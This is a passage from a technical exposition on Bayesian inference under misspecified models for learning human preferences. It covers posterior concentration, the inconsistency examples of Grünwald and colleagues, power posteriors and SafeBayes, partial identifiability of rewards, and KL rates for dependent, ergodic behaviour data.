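Together, the conditions imply that the posterior probability beyond a distance Mεₙ from q* goes to zero if the constant M is large enough, because the evidence against each piece then grows faster than the number of pieces.

The pieces must be convex because the posterior adds up likelihoods over a whole piece. The average likelihood of a piece is a product of successive predictions, each of which is a mixture of the piece's members. A convex piece contains these mixtures, so every prediction satisfies the same bound, and the bounds multiply. Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove this step without the statistical tests used in the original proof. They also show that a convex piece has a suitable power if every member's divergence exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount.

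For a correct model, a simpler measure of distance would do. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is the sum, or integral, of (√q − √p)². When q* = p, the expected value of √(q/p) is one minus half this distance, so any distribution at a positive Hellinger distance from the truth loses ground at a known rate. Under misspecification the corresponding quantity can exceed one. Let Anna's true rate be 60 per cent and let the model contain only 80 and 30 per cent. The 80 per cent hypothesis is the KL minimiser, but the expected square root of the likelihood ratio of the other hypothesis to it is

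0.6 · √(0.3/0.8) + 0.4 · √(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.12

A bound that grows by a factor of 1.12 every morning is useless. With α = 0.1 instead of one half, the expectation is 0.997, so the bound shrinks, though slowly. For small α, one minus this expectation is approximately α times the difference in KL divergence, which is positive by the definition of q*. If the whole model is convex, a Hellinger distance that weights each squared difference in proportion to p/q* works.

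In regression, an analyst may assume normal errors when the true errors have another shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the theorem to show that the posterior can still concentrate on the true regression function, provided that the errors are independent of the inputs, have mean zero and have sufficiently thin tails. The functions must also be bounded and their class not too complex.

### A classification problem in which more data do not help

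Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that the posterior can favour bad hypotheses for ever. In their example, the task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, using an infinite list of classifiers that each report a different feature of the input. One good classifier is wrong on, say, 20 per cent of examples. Each of the others is wrong on 30 per cent, because they are all correct on the 40 per cent of examples that are easy and guess independently on the other 60 per cent.

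To apply Bayes' rule, the observer turns each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every input. The prior over the error rate can be uniform. The prior over classifiers has a heavy tail: the k-th classifier has probability roughly 1/k, apart from slower-growing factors. The good classifier, with an error rate of 20 per cent, is the KL minimiser.

After n examples, the probability that a given bad classifier has been right by chance on all the hard ones is about 2^(−0.6n). We can therefore expect one such lucky classifier among the first 2^(0.6n) or so. Its prior probability is about 2^(−0.6n), and its likelihood is close to 1. The good classifier's likelihood is about 2^(−0.72n), because a 20 per cent error rate has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The posterior therefore favours the lucky classifier by a factor that grows exponentially with n. That classifier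 soon misclassifies new examples, but another lucky one further down the list replaces it.

In Grünwald and Langford's example, the law of large numbers holds for each classifier but not uniformly across all of them. They show that when the best available error rate is 20 per cent, the Bayesian classifier's error rate can stay arbitrarily close to 36 per cent, however much data arrives. This can happen with any fixed prior probability below one on the good classifier. If that classifier's probability model were correct, such a prior would guarantee that the posterior finds it.

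The result depends on the tail of the prior. If the prior probability of the k-th classifier falls roughly as 1/k², the argument no longer produces a failure when the best error rate is 20 per cent, but the Bayesian error rate can still approach 7.2 per cent when the best is 5 per cent. Even where the posterior fails, a rule that minimises the observed error plus a penalty for low prior probability finds the best error rate. The posterior would also succeed if the set of classifiers had a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which limits how many different ways the classifiers can label a set of inputs, because uniform convergence would then hold.

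### Linear regression with easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) looked for the same problem in a standard method in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They simulated up to 50 normally distributed input variables and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The observer averaged over linear models that used the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50, with conventional priors on the coefficients and the noise variance.

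In one version of the experiment, the noise variance was constant, as the models assume, and equal to 1/40. In the other, each data point was easy or ordinary with equal probability. At an easy point all inputs and the outcome were zero, so the point lay exactly on the correct regression function. An ordinary point had a noise variance of 1/20, so the overall variance was still 1/40. In both versions, the KL minimiser has the same four inputs, the true coefficients and a variance of 1/40.

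With constant noise, the standard posterior did very well. With easy points, it favoured models with far too many inputs, and its squared prediction error was about three times that of the KL minimiser until about 100 observations. It also underestimated its own errors. It recovered eventually, but raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 delayed this considerably. The same change made no visible difference when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs the posterior would probably never recover, though they do not prove it.

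They also fixed the model at 50 inputs, so there was no choice among models. The posterior still did badly at first and then recovered very slowly. The effects were smaller but still present when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. One alternative prior worked well until the share of easy points increased. They deliberately chose an unfavourable design, and they leave open how often real data behave like this.

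### How a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict well

An observer predicts the next choice by averaging the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. If the model is not convex, this average may lie outside it and fit the truth better than any single member.

The set of Bradley–Terry models is not convex, so a mixture of them can predict better than the best single model. The person in the earlier example prefers A to B and B to C, and slips on one choice in twenty whatever the stakes. If each pair is offered equally often, the KL minimiser has reward gaps of 2.31 and an expected log-loss of 0.220. Two extreme sets of rewards, with gaps of 10 in the order A, B, C and in the reverse order, do much worse, with expected log-losses of 0.67 and 12.7. But a mixture that puts 95 per cent of the weight on the first and 5 per cent on the second gives the preferred option a 95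 per cent chance in all three pairings, which matches the person's behaviour. Its expected log-loss is 0.199.

In the regression experiment, the bad regression functions agree at the easy points and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture can make very confident predictions at the easy points and less confident ones elsewhere. The true distribution also has this pattern, but no single model with constant noise can reproduce it. The mixture's improvement in log-loss at the easy points outweighs the harm from its poor predictions elsewhere.

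Bayes' rule favours this because it scores a group of hypotheses by their joint predictions. Even under misspecification, the total log-loss of the Bayesian predictions exceeds that of the KL minimiser by at most a small amount, which in this experiment grows like 3 · log n, and it can also be lower. After about 90 observations, it was lower by more than 30 units. If the prior and model were right, a lead this large over the true parameter value would have probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, by Markov's inequality. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead hypercompression. It is a problem for an observer who wants the coefficients, though not for one who cares only about log-loss.

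Making the model convex by adding all mixtures would restore concentration, but the new KL minimiser might not be what the observer wants. Grünwald and Langford point out that, in classification, the mixture with the lowest log-loss can make more errors than the best single classifier.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair uses a generalised posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power λ:

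Π_{n,λ}(A) ∝ ∫_A exp(−λ · n · R_n(θ)) dΠ(θ)

Ordinary Bayesian updating has λ = 1, and with λ = 0 the observer never learns. A λ below one gives the prior more influence, which penalises hypotheses that fit the data only by luck. In the classification example with λ = 0.5, the good classifier's penalty is 0.36 bits per example instead of 0.72. A bad classifier with a perfect record still has a penalty of 0.6 bits because its prior probability is low. The lowest penalty for a bad classifier is about 0.41 bits, for one further up the list that makes a few errors, so the posterior favours the good classifier.

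The right power depends on the unknown truth. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses it from several candidates by going through the data in order for each one. Before each observation, it computes the generalised posterior from the earlier observations. It then records the log-loss on that observation, averaged over parameter values drawn from this posterior. It picks the power with the smallest total loss.

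The order of averaging matters when choosing λ. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two hypotheses that give the next choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their mixture gives it 0.5, for a log-loss of 0.69, but their average log-loss is 1.20. A conventional Bayesian choice of λ would use the mixture's log-loss and so favour posteriors whose mixture predicts well. In the experiments, this led to powers close to one and did not help. SafeBayes uses the average log-loss. No parameter value has a lower expected log-loss than the KL minimiser, so a value drawn at random from the posterior cannot beat it in expectation.

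With easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the same error as it did with constant noise, which is as good as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information. In the averaging experiments with a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes concentrates on the KL minimiser if the prior puts enough probability near the minimiser and the ratios between the model's densities are bounded. These ratios are unbounded in normal regression, but they are at most 148 in a Bradley–Terry model with reward differences between −5 and 5. The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors after 1, 2, …, n observations, not to the last posterior alone.

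The main drawback of SafeBayes is the computation it requires. The averaging experiments used 25 candidate powers, so 1,000 observations would require 25,000 posteriors. A lower power also slows learning when the model is right. No fixed positive power changes the KL minimiser, because multiplying R(θ) by a positive constant does not move its lowest point. SafeBayes can therefore help an observer reach the best-fitting preferences, but those may still differ from the true ones.

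Later work has not settled how to choose the power. Grünwald and van Ommen found that neither the main version of their method nor one that scores the posterior mean was clearly better, but *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) found the main version better in its examples. For a model of how word meanings change, Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, instead use the lowest power at which a test of fit does not reject the model at the 10 per cent level.

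*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that in moderate to large samples the power has no meaningful effect on predictions, so searching for the value that predicts best is an ill-defined problem. This result applies once the sample is large enough for the posterior to have concentrated. The failures Grünwald and van Ommen report occur before that point, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that the power matters mainly when the model is large for the amount of data.

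### Whether models of choice are at risk

A Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed, finite list of rewards cannot fail permanently in this way if the rewards and the rationality coefficient are bounded. The log-loss is then continuous and bounded, and a finite net covers the parameters. The argument applies to the standard likelihood for inverse reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, since the Q-values change continuously with the rewards. In the example with occasional slips, the mixture of two extreme reward functions predicts well, but the posterior cannot maintain it. Each slip multiplies the odds against the first reward function by at least e¹⁰, and each correct choice multiplies the odds against the second by at least as much. To maintain a good mixture, the posterior would constantly need new hypotheses that happen to fit the record, and a model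 with few parameters soon runs out of them.

The guarantee is weaker for a model with many parameters. The regression with 50 fixed inputs also had finitely many parameters, yet the posterior took far longer to recover than it would have under a correct model. A reward function with hundreds of features could behave similarly if some comparisons are nearly certain and others are very noisy, like the easy and ordinary points. This is an extrapolation, since neither failure involved choices between options.

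Permanent failure becomes possible if the model can keep adding features, or if rewards can be arbitrary functions of an unlimited description of the options. Grünwald and Langford's classification model and Bradley–Terry are both special cases of logistic regression, but Grünwald and Langford proved their result only for classifiers that output 0 or 1. They left open whether it extends to real-valued scores such as rewards. For such large models of choice, showing that the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser requires an argument about the prior and the model's complexity, such as Kleijn and van der Vaart's.

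## When several parameters fit equally well

The proof that the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser assumed that there is only one. If several parameter values share the smallest divergence, the posterior still concentrates on the set of those values, but Hashidate notes in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) that it need not converge.

After n choices, the log posterior odds between two parameter values are the log prior odds, plus n times the difference in their divergences, plus a sampling error that typically grows like √n. If the divergences differ, the term proportional to n eventually dominates. If they are equal, that term vanishes, and the outcome depends on whether the two values make different predictions.

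### Two hypotheses on opposite sides of the truth

Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B and picks A half the time. The observer allows only two probabilities for A, 1/4 and 3/4, and considers them equally likely. In the Bradley–Terry model these correspond to reward differences of −1.10 and 1.10. Both have a KL divergence of 0.144 from the truth.

Each A multiplies the odds on 3/4 by 3, and each B divides them by 3. The log odds are therefore log 3 times the surplus of A's over B's, which is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability. The surplus has mean zero and standard deviation √n after n choices. After 10,000 choices, the numbers of A's and B's differ by about 67 or more in half of all records, which gives odds of at least about 10³² to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. The observer is at least 99 per cent certain of one hypothesis or the other in about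 96 per cent of records.

This certainty does not last, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. The observer will switch indefinitely between near-certainty that the person prefers A and near-certainty that she prefers B. The first 10,000 choices contain about 40 changes of leader on average, but these come in clusters, and in half of all records the same hypothesis leads throughout the last 5,000 choices. A surplus of 100 has an even chance of disappearing within about 22,000 further choices, although the average wait is infinite. A posterior that has been stable for thousands of choices may therefore not have converged.

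Exact ties are rare, but near ties look similar until many choices have been recorded. If the person picks A 51 per cent of the time, 3/4 is the only minimiser, but the other hypothesis is still ahead in about a quarter of records after 1,000 choices and in about 2 per cent after 10,000.

### Parameters that no record can separate

Two parameter values can also tie because they give every possible record the same probability. Sampling error then has no effect on the posterior odds between them, which stay equal to the prior odds. Statisticians say the data do not identify the parameter, or identify it only partially. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between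 whole sequences of behaviour.

The scale of rewards is the simplest case, because choices depend only on the product of the rationality coefficient β and the difference in value between options. Suppose the data fix this product at 2 for a pair of dishes, and the observer's prior was uniform between 0 and 10 for both β and the difference in value. Even with unlimited data, a 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.24 to 8.2. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the reward weights to add up to one. This fixes the units, but the observer still cannot tell whether a user who chooses erratically has weak preferences or is careless.

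Asking a different kind of question can supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward of each answer from a language model as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The paper proposes also learning how often each answer exceeds two fixed thresholds. If 84 per cent of judgements place an answer above 0 and 50 per cent place it above 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

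When choices have later consequences, quite different rewards can produce the same policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole course of action, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same whatever the agent does. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the choice probabilities do not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, when the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, behaviour identifies rewards for state–action pairs only up to potential shaping, however rich the data.

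The man in the hall, who reaches the garden by way of the porch, is an example. Suppose the garden is worth 1 to him, and Φ is 1 on the porch and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the porch then earns 0.9, and walking on to the garden earns 1 − 1 = 0. These rewards match the rival hypothesis that he values only the porch. If the path to the garden is the only way off the porch, we can't tell the two hypotheses apart even from his later movements.

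With four states and three actions in each, there are twelve rewards, but the policy contains only eight free probabilities. It therefore leaves four dimensions of the reward undetermined, which correspond to the four values of Φ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that knowing the reward of one action in every state supplies exactly the four missing constraints. Observing experts who plan over different horizons can also identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

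An observer can make some predictions without knowing which hypothesis is true. If someone leaves a snack in the kitchen that the man is known to value at 0.5, both hypotheses predict that, with β = 2, he will choose the porch door 69 per cent of the time. If someone blocks the path to the garden, the predictions differ. A man who wants the garden now has no reason to prefer either door, while one who wants the porch still goes there 86 per cent of the time. The observer can therefore ignore the tie when predicting the effect of snacks, but not when planning to redesign the garden.

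Finally, the data may contain no comparison between some of the options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry identifies reward differences only between options that the observed comparisons link, directly or through other options. If a person compares teas only with teas and coffees only with coffees, the observer can learn the ranking within each group but not whether she likes tea better than coffee. Xing represents the options as a graph, with a link between any two that someone has compared. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the choice probabilities exactly and the graph is connected, the rewards are unique up to an added constant. Repeated comparisons between one tea and one coffee would be enough to connect the two groups.

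### When convexity leaves one minimiser

Convexity can rule out the kind of tie in the coin example. Suppose two distributions have the same expected log-loss but give different probabilities to some outcome that actually occurs. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, an equal mixture of the two has a lower expected log-loss than either. If the prior's support contains all such mixtures, the two distributions cannot both be minimisers. In the coin example, the equal mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, the true probability, so an observer who allowed every probability between 1/4 and 3/4 would have a single minimiser.

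Hashidate adds the condition that every outcome must have positive true probability, and gives an example of what happens without it. There are four outcomes with true probabilities ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the hypotheses form the line segment between (0.4, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.15). The segment is convex, but every hypothesis on it gives each of the two outcomes that occur a probability of 0.4. They all have a KL divergence of 0.223, so they are all minimisers.

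Suppose the outcomes are four dishes and the diner never orders the last two. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, one end of the segment means she values the third dish 1.10 more than the fourth, and the other end means the reverse. The posterior over the segment equals the prior after any number of meals. If she ordered each of the last two dishes 1 per cent of the time and each of the first two 49 per cent, the midpoint would be the only minimiser. The observer would then need about 1,600 meals on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the midpoint over either end.

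The log-loss of Bradley–Terry models is convex in the rewards, so it has no separate minima, even though the models do not form a convex set of distributions. This does not hold for inverse reinforcement learning in general, because Q-values involve a maximum over later actions. Two very different reward functions can therefore fit equally well while a compromise between them fits worse. Convexity also does not rule out ties caused by potential shaping, since mixing two hypotheses with identical predictions produces the same predictions.

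### How the posterior selects among exact ties

When many parameter values make the same best-fitting predictions, the posterior may still favour some of them. Jin illustrates this with a worker who wants to explain an unsuccessful career by her ability, q, and her circumstances, c, both between 0 and 1. In her model, two measures of success have means q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a fixed threshold, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The true means are both zero. Two explanations fit perfectly. Either her ability is zero, whatever her circumstances, or her ability and circumstances both equal d, which makes c − d and q − c zero.

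After n observations, the data cannot rule out parameter values whose divergence is within roughly 1/n of the minimum. Around the zero-ability line, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the remaining values form a strip about 1/√n wide. Around the point (d, d), they form a disc of radius about 1/√n and area about 1/n. A smooth prior gives each region a probability roughly proportional to its area. The odds in favour of zero ability therefore grow like √n, so the worker comes to blame herself.

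Jin calls the exponents, ½ for the line and 1 for the point, local learning coefficients. By the theorem, the posterior concentrates on the minimisers with the smallest coefficient if the prior is smooth and positive everywhere and the model meets certain regularity conditions. The prior density affects the odds only by a constant factor, but it still matters among minimisers with the same coefficient, as on the diner's segment.

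Explanations that require fewer exact coincidences tend to have smaller coefficients, so Bayes' rule contains a form of Occam's razor. But the result also depends on how quickly the fit worsens near each minimiser. If the model replaces c − d and q − c with their cubes, the fit around (d, d) becomes much flatter and its coefficient falls to 1/3. The odds then grow in favour of the more complicated explanation, but only like n^(1/6), which is a factor of ten after a million observations. With realistic amounts of data, an ordinary difference in prior density could outweigh that factor.

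A tiny misspecification can change which point the posterior selects. Jin adds a third measure to the version with cubes. The worker's model treats this measure as a penalty for a mismatch between ability and circumstances, so its predicted mean is never positive. If the true mean is zero, the coefficient at (d, d) is 5/12, and the posterior selects that point. If the true mean is some positive number τ, however small, the coefficient there rises to 2/3 and the posterior selects zero ability instead, even though the set of minimisers is the same. The reversal should become noticeable only when n is larger than about 1/τ², or 10,000 observations for τ = 0.01.

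Jin's main theorem assumes that all the minimisers imply the same distribution of data, which excludes the coin example. Local geometry shifts the log odds between minimisers by a multiple of log n, but if their predictions differ, the log odds also fluctuate on the scale of √n. After 10,000 observations, a shift of ½ · log n is 4.6, while the log odds in the coin example have a standard deviation of 110.

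### Enlarging the behavioural model

An observer who suspects misspecification can expand the model to include whatever it lacks. Adding parameter values never raises the smallest KL divergence and often lowers it. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expects psychology and machine learning to provide more accurate behavioural models, but thinks none will ever be completely free of misspecification.

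A better-fitting model can also have more minimisers. For the person who prefers A to B and B to C but slips on one choice in twenty, Bradley–Terry has a single minimiser when all three pairings are equally common, with a reward gap of 2.31 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. Suppose the observer adds hypotheses under which she takes the option with the higher reward except for slips at a fixed rate. A rate of 5 per cent fits perfectly, but these hypotheses use only the order of the rewards, so rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit exactly as well as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The correct model therefore leaves open the size of the gaps, which the misspecified model had fixed.

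Xing proves a similar result for a model of limited attention, in which the log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus an attention multiplier times the reward difference. With no default tendency, log odds of 1 could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention, or a difference of 10 with an attention multiplier of 0.1. They could also come from a reward difference of −1 with full attention and a default of 2, in which case the person usually picks the worse option. More choices of the same kind cannot separate these explanations. Other measurements may help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the gap between options that single choices did not.

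### Can behaviour separate preferences from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who allows every possible relation between rewards and behaviour. They call such a relation a planner, meaning a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's entire policy. The observer then has to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

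If any planner is allowed, every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because for each one, some planner produces that policy. Observing the person in more environments does not help, since a planner can fit any behaviour there too. A helper also has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy is a prior that favours simple hypotheses, meaning those that a short computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because some absurd explanations add very little to the description of the policy. Anna may want nothing and just follow her policy, she may want only to do whatever she does, or she may want to avoid whatever she does and always choose the action she wants least. Any explanation of the policy must contain enough information to generate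 it, so none can be much simpler than these.

Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little to its length. Suppose the sensible explanation is that Anna wants tea and is fairly good at getting what she wants. The reversed explanation is that she hates tea and is just as good at getting what she hates. If the reversed explanation takes three more bits to describe, and the prior halves with each bit, the sensible one is only 8 times as probable, and observing more of her behaviour won't change that ratio.

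The argument also depends on the sensible explanation being longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. A sensible explanation must specify which behaviour is a bias and how large the bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate. They argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person.

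The claim that simplicity favours the absurd explanations is open to doubt. If something like a planner and a reward function produces the behaviour, a sensible explanation may be the shortest way to generate it, even if that explanation is long. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the policy. An argument like the one for the absurd explanations would also seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since a "law" could just list everything that happens. Few people would accept that conclusion. But the comparison with physics has limits, because a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function, and then the shortest description of its behaviour would not contain one either. The reversed explanation also remains about as simple as the sensible one. It is proved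 that any reward function fits some planner, but whether simplicity favours the absurd explanations depends on how human behaviour arises.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) lists other ways to choose between parameters that fit equally well, including reliable statements of preference and interventions. It also proves that more passive data cannot settle the choice. If two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions, any procedure acts the same way in both, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

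Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose every option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 70 per cent of the time. However many choices the observer sees, the odds between these two explanations never move from their prior value.

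By contrast, an observer who controls the outcomes can identify confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures more heavily the more she expects success. The observer makes an option the user favours fail every time she chooses it. An unbiased user eventually abandons the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. If the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures identifies the bias with any desired reliability. The test cannot detect a user who sees all failures correctly but misses some successes, because she reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias. Their observer also compares only two specified kinds of user, and behaviour alone cannot justify the assumption that rules out all other planners.

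## Long records of behaviour and ergodic sampling

The proof that the posterior concentrates on the KL minimiser assumed that choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Real behaviour usually comes as a trajectory, in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. For example, a shopper who bought rice yesterday is unlikely to need it today. But the proof used independence only to obtain the law of large numbers, and for many dependent processes the ergodic theorem gives the same convergence of averages.

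### Stationary and ergodic processes

A process is stationary if any block of consecutive observations has the same joint distribution no matter when the block starts. If a person's choice of morning drink is stationary, three teas in a row are as likely in October as in March. Stationarity rules out trends, but it allows one morning's drink to depend on the previous morning's.

A process is ergodic if averages over one long run equal averages over the whole distribution. *Gibbs posterior convergence and the thermodynamic formalism* (McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which a stationary process is ergodic if every invariant event has probability zero or one. An event is invariant if dropping the first observation of a record never changes whether the event occurs. "Anna has tea on more than half of all mornings in the long run" is an invariant event,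 since one morning cannot change a long-run share. If that event has probability one half, her process is not ergodic, and a single record, however long, can show only one of the two outcomes.

The ergodic theorem, which Birkhoff proved in 1931, states that for a stationary ergodic process the average of any function of the observations converges to its expected value with probability one, if that value is finite. The law of large numbers is the special case of independent observations. Dependence does not change the limit, but it can slow convergence a lot. If Anna repeats the previous day's drink 95 per cent of the time, whichever it was, then 1,900 mornings determine her long-run share of teas about as precisely as 100 independent mornings would.

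In a finite Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. If every state can eventually lead to every other, the chain has a single set of long-run visit frequencies. Such a chain is ergodic if its starting state is drawn from those frequencies, and long-run averages have the same limits however the starting state is chosen.

### The KL rate of a trajectory

For dependent data, the likelihood of a record is a product of conditional probabilities, each given everything observed before. The KL divergence between the true and modelled distributions of the whole record generally grows in proportion to its length, so the useful quantity is the KL rate, the long-run divergence per observation:

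h(θ) = lim (1/n) · E[log(p(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ))]

In a Markov decision process, the states and actions of inverse reinforcement learning, this limit has a simple form. Let π(a | s) be the person's actual policy, which does not change over time, and π_θ(a | s) the policy that the behavioural model assigns to θ. Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. The true probability of a trajectory is

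ρ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

If the observer knows ρ and T, the model gives the same product with π_θ in place of π. The factors that describe the environment cancel in the ratio, and the log-likelihood ratio of the truth to the model is

log(π(a₁ | s₁) / π_θ(a₁ | s₁)) + … + log(π(aₙ | sₙ) / π_θ(aₙ | sₙ))

Each term depends only on the current state and action, so the ergodic theorem applies to the average. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that the person spends in state s. The pair (s, a) then occurs with frequency d(s) · π(a | s), which gives

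h(θ) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · log(π(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)) = Σ_s d(s) · D(π(·|s)‖π_θ(·|s))

The KL rate is therefore an average of the divergences in each state, weighted by how often the person visits that state. The visit frequencies depend on the environment and the person's actual behaviour, not on θ. A state she never visits has no weight, even if the model is badly wrong there.

To adapt the finite-net argument for uniform convergence, we need only apply the ergodic theorem to the highest and lowest log-losses in each ball. For the finite, bounded models this argument covers, the posterior therefore concentrates on the parameter values that minimise h(θ).

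The result still holds when some of the assumptions are relaxed. If the observer has the wrong transition probabilities, the error adds a constant to h(θ), but it also distorts the Q-values and so can move the minimiser. If the person's choices depend on more than the current state, the minimiser still depends only on how often the person takes each action in each state. For example, an observer who treats Anna's mornings as independent will settle on 50 per cent tea whether she tosses a coin or strictly alternates. If the data consist of many short trajectories that start independently, each trajectory counts as one observation, and the expected number of visits to a state in a trajectory replaces d(s).

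### A person who errs one time in ten

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards differ by either 1 or 3. She picks the better one 90 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. The observer knows the gaps but assumes that she picks the better option with probability σ(θ · gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The parameter θ measures the strength of her preferences or, equivalently, the reliability of her choices. The value θ = log 9 ≈ 2.20 fits her choices perfectly when the gap is 1, but a gap of 3 requires a third of that, about 0.73, so no single value fits both.

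The gaps come in runs. If a gap of 1 gives way to a gap of 3 with probability 5 per cent after each choice, and the reverse change has the same probability, each gap makes up half of the record in the long run. If the reverse change has probability 45 per cent instead, gaps of 1 make up 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent. Writing w for this share, the KL rate is

h(θ) = w · D(0.9‖σ(θ)) + (1 − w) · D(0.9‖σ(3θ))

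where D(0.9‖q) is the divergence between choosing the better option with probability 0.9 and with probability q. The derivative of D(0.9‖σ(g · θ)) with respect to θ is g · (σ(g · θ) − 0.9), so the minimiser solves

w · (σ(θ) − 0.9) + 3 · (1 − w) · (σ(3θ) − 0.9) = 0

For w = 0.5 this simplifies to σ(θ) + 3σ(3θ) = 3.6. At θ = 1.02 the left-hand side is 0.735 + 3 × 0.955, or 3.60. The log-loss is convex in θ, so there is no other solution. The other shares work the same way:

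| Share of choices with gap 1 | KL minimiser θ | Fitted accuracy at gap 1 | Fitted accuracy at gap 3 | KL rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 68% | 91% | 0.014 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 73% | 96% | 0.056 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 87% | 99.6% | 0.029 |

The person's true accuracy is 90 per cent in all three rows, but the preference strength that the observer infers is about two and a half times as large in the last row as in the first. A large gap affects the estimate more than a small one because the equation multiplies its error by 3, so the minimiser for equal shares, 1.02, is much closer to 0.73 than to 2.20.

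If she chose according to σ(θ₀ · gap) for some θ₀, both divergences would be zero at θ₀ and the shares would not matter. An observer can therefore test for this kind of misspecification by fitting the small-gap and large-gap choices separately. Here the two estimates would approach 2.20 and 0.73.

The shares may also depend on the person. Someone who avoids shops with poor alternatives will mostly face small gaps between options, and the observer will infer that she has stronger preferences than an equally error-prone person who shops anywhere.

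### A general theorem for dependent data

A finite Markov decision process is an easy case. In harder cases, human behaviour may depend on the distant past, and the space of hypotheses may be infinite-dimensional. Shalizi's 2009 paper gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates, without requiring the data to be independent or Markov, or any hypothesis to be correct.

The main assumption about the data is asymptotic equipartition. Let L_n(θ) be the likelihood of the record under θ divided by its true probability. For each θ,

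(1/n) · log L_n(θ) → −h(θ)

with probability one. The name comes from a theorem of information theory about the truth itself. For a stationary ergodic process with finitely many outcomes, −(1/n) · log p(x₁, …, xₙ) converges to a constant H, so nearly all the records that actually occur have a probability of roughly exp(−nH). Shalizi needs the version for likelihood ratios, which holds, for example, when the truth is such a process and every hypothesis is a Markov chain with strictly positive transition probabilities.

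Convergence at each θ separately is not enough for a flexible family of hypotheses, as in the example of the repeated patterns of teas and coffees. Shalizi therefore uses sets of hypotheses, G_n, that grow to fill the whole space, but slowly enough that the log-likelihoods converge uniformly on each set. The prior probability outside G_n must be at most α · exp(−βn), where α is a constant and β is more than twice h(Θ), the smallest KL rate that the prior allows.

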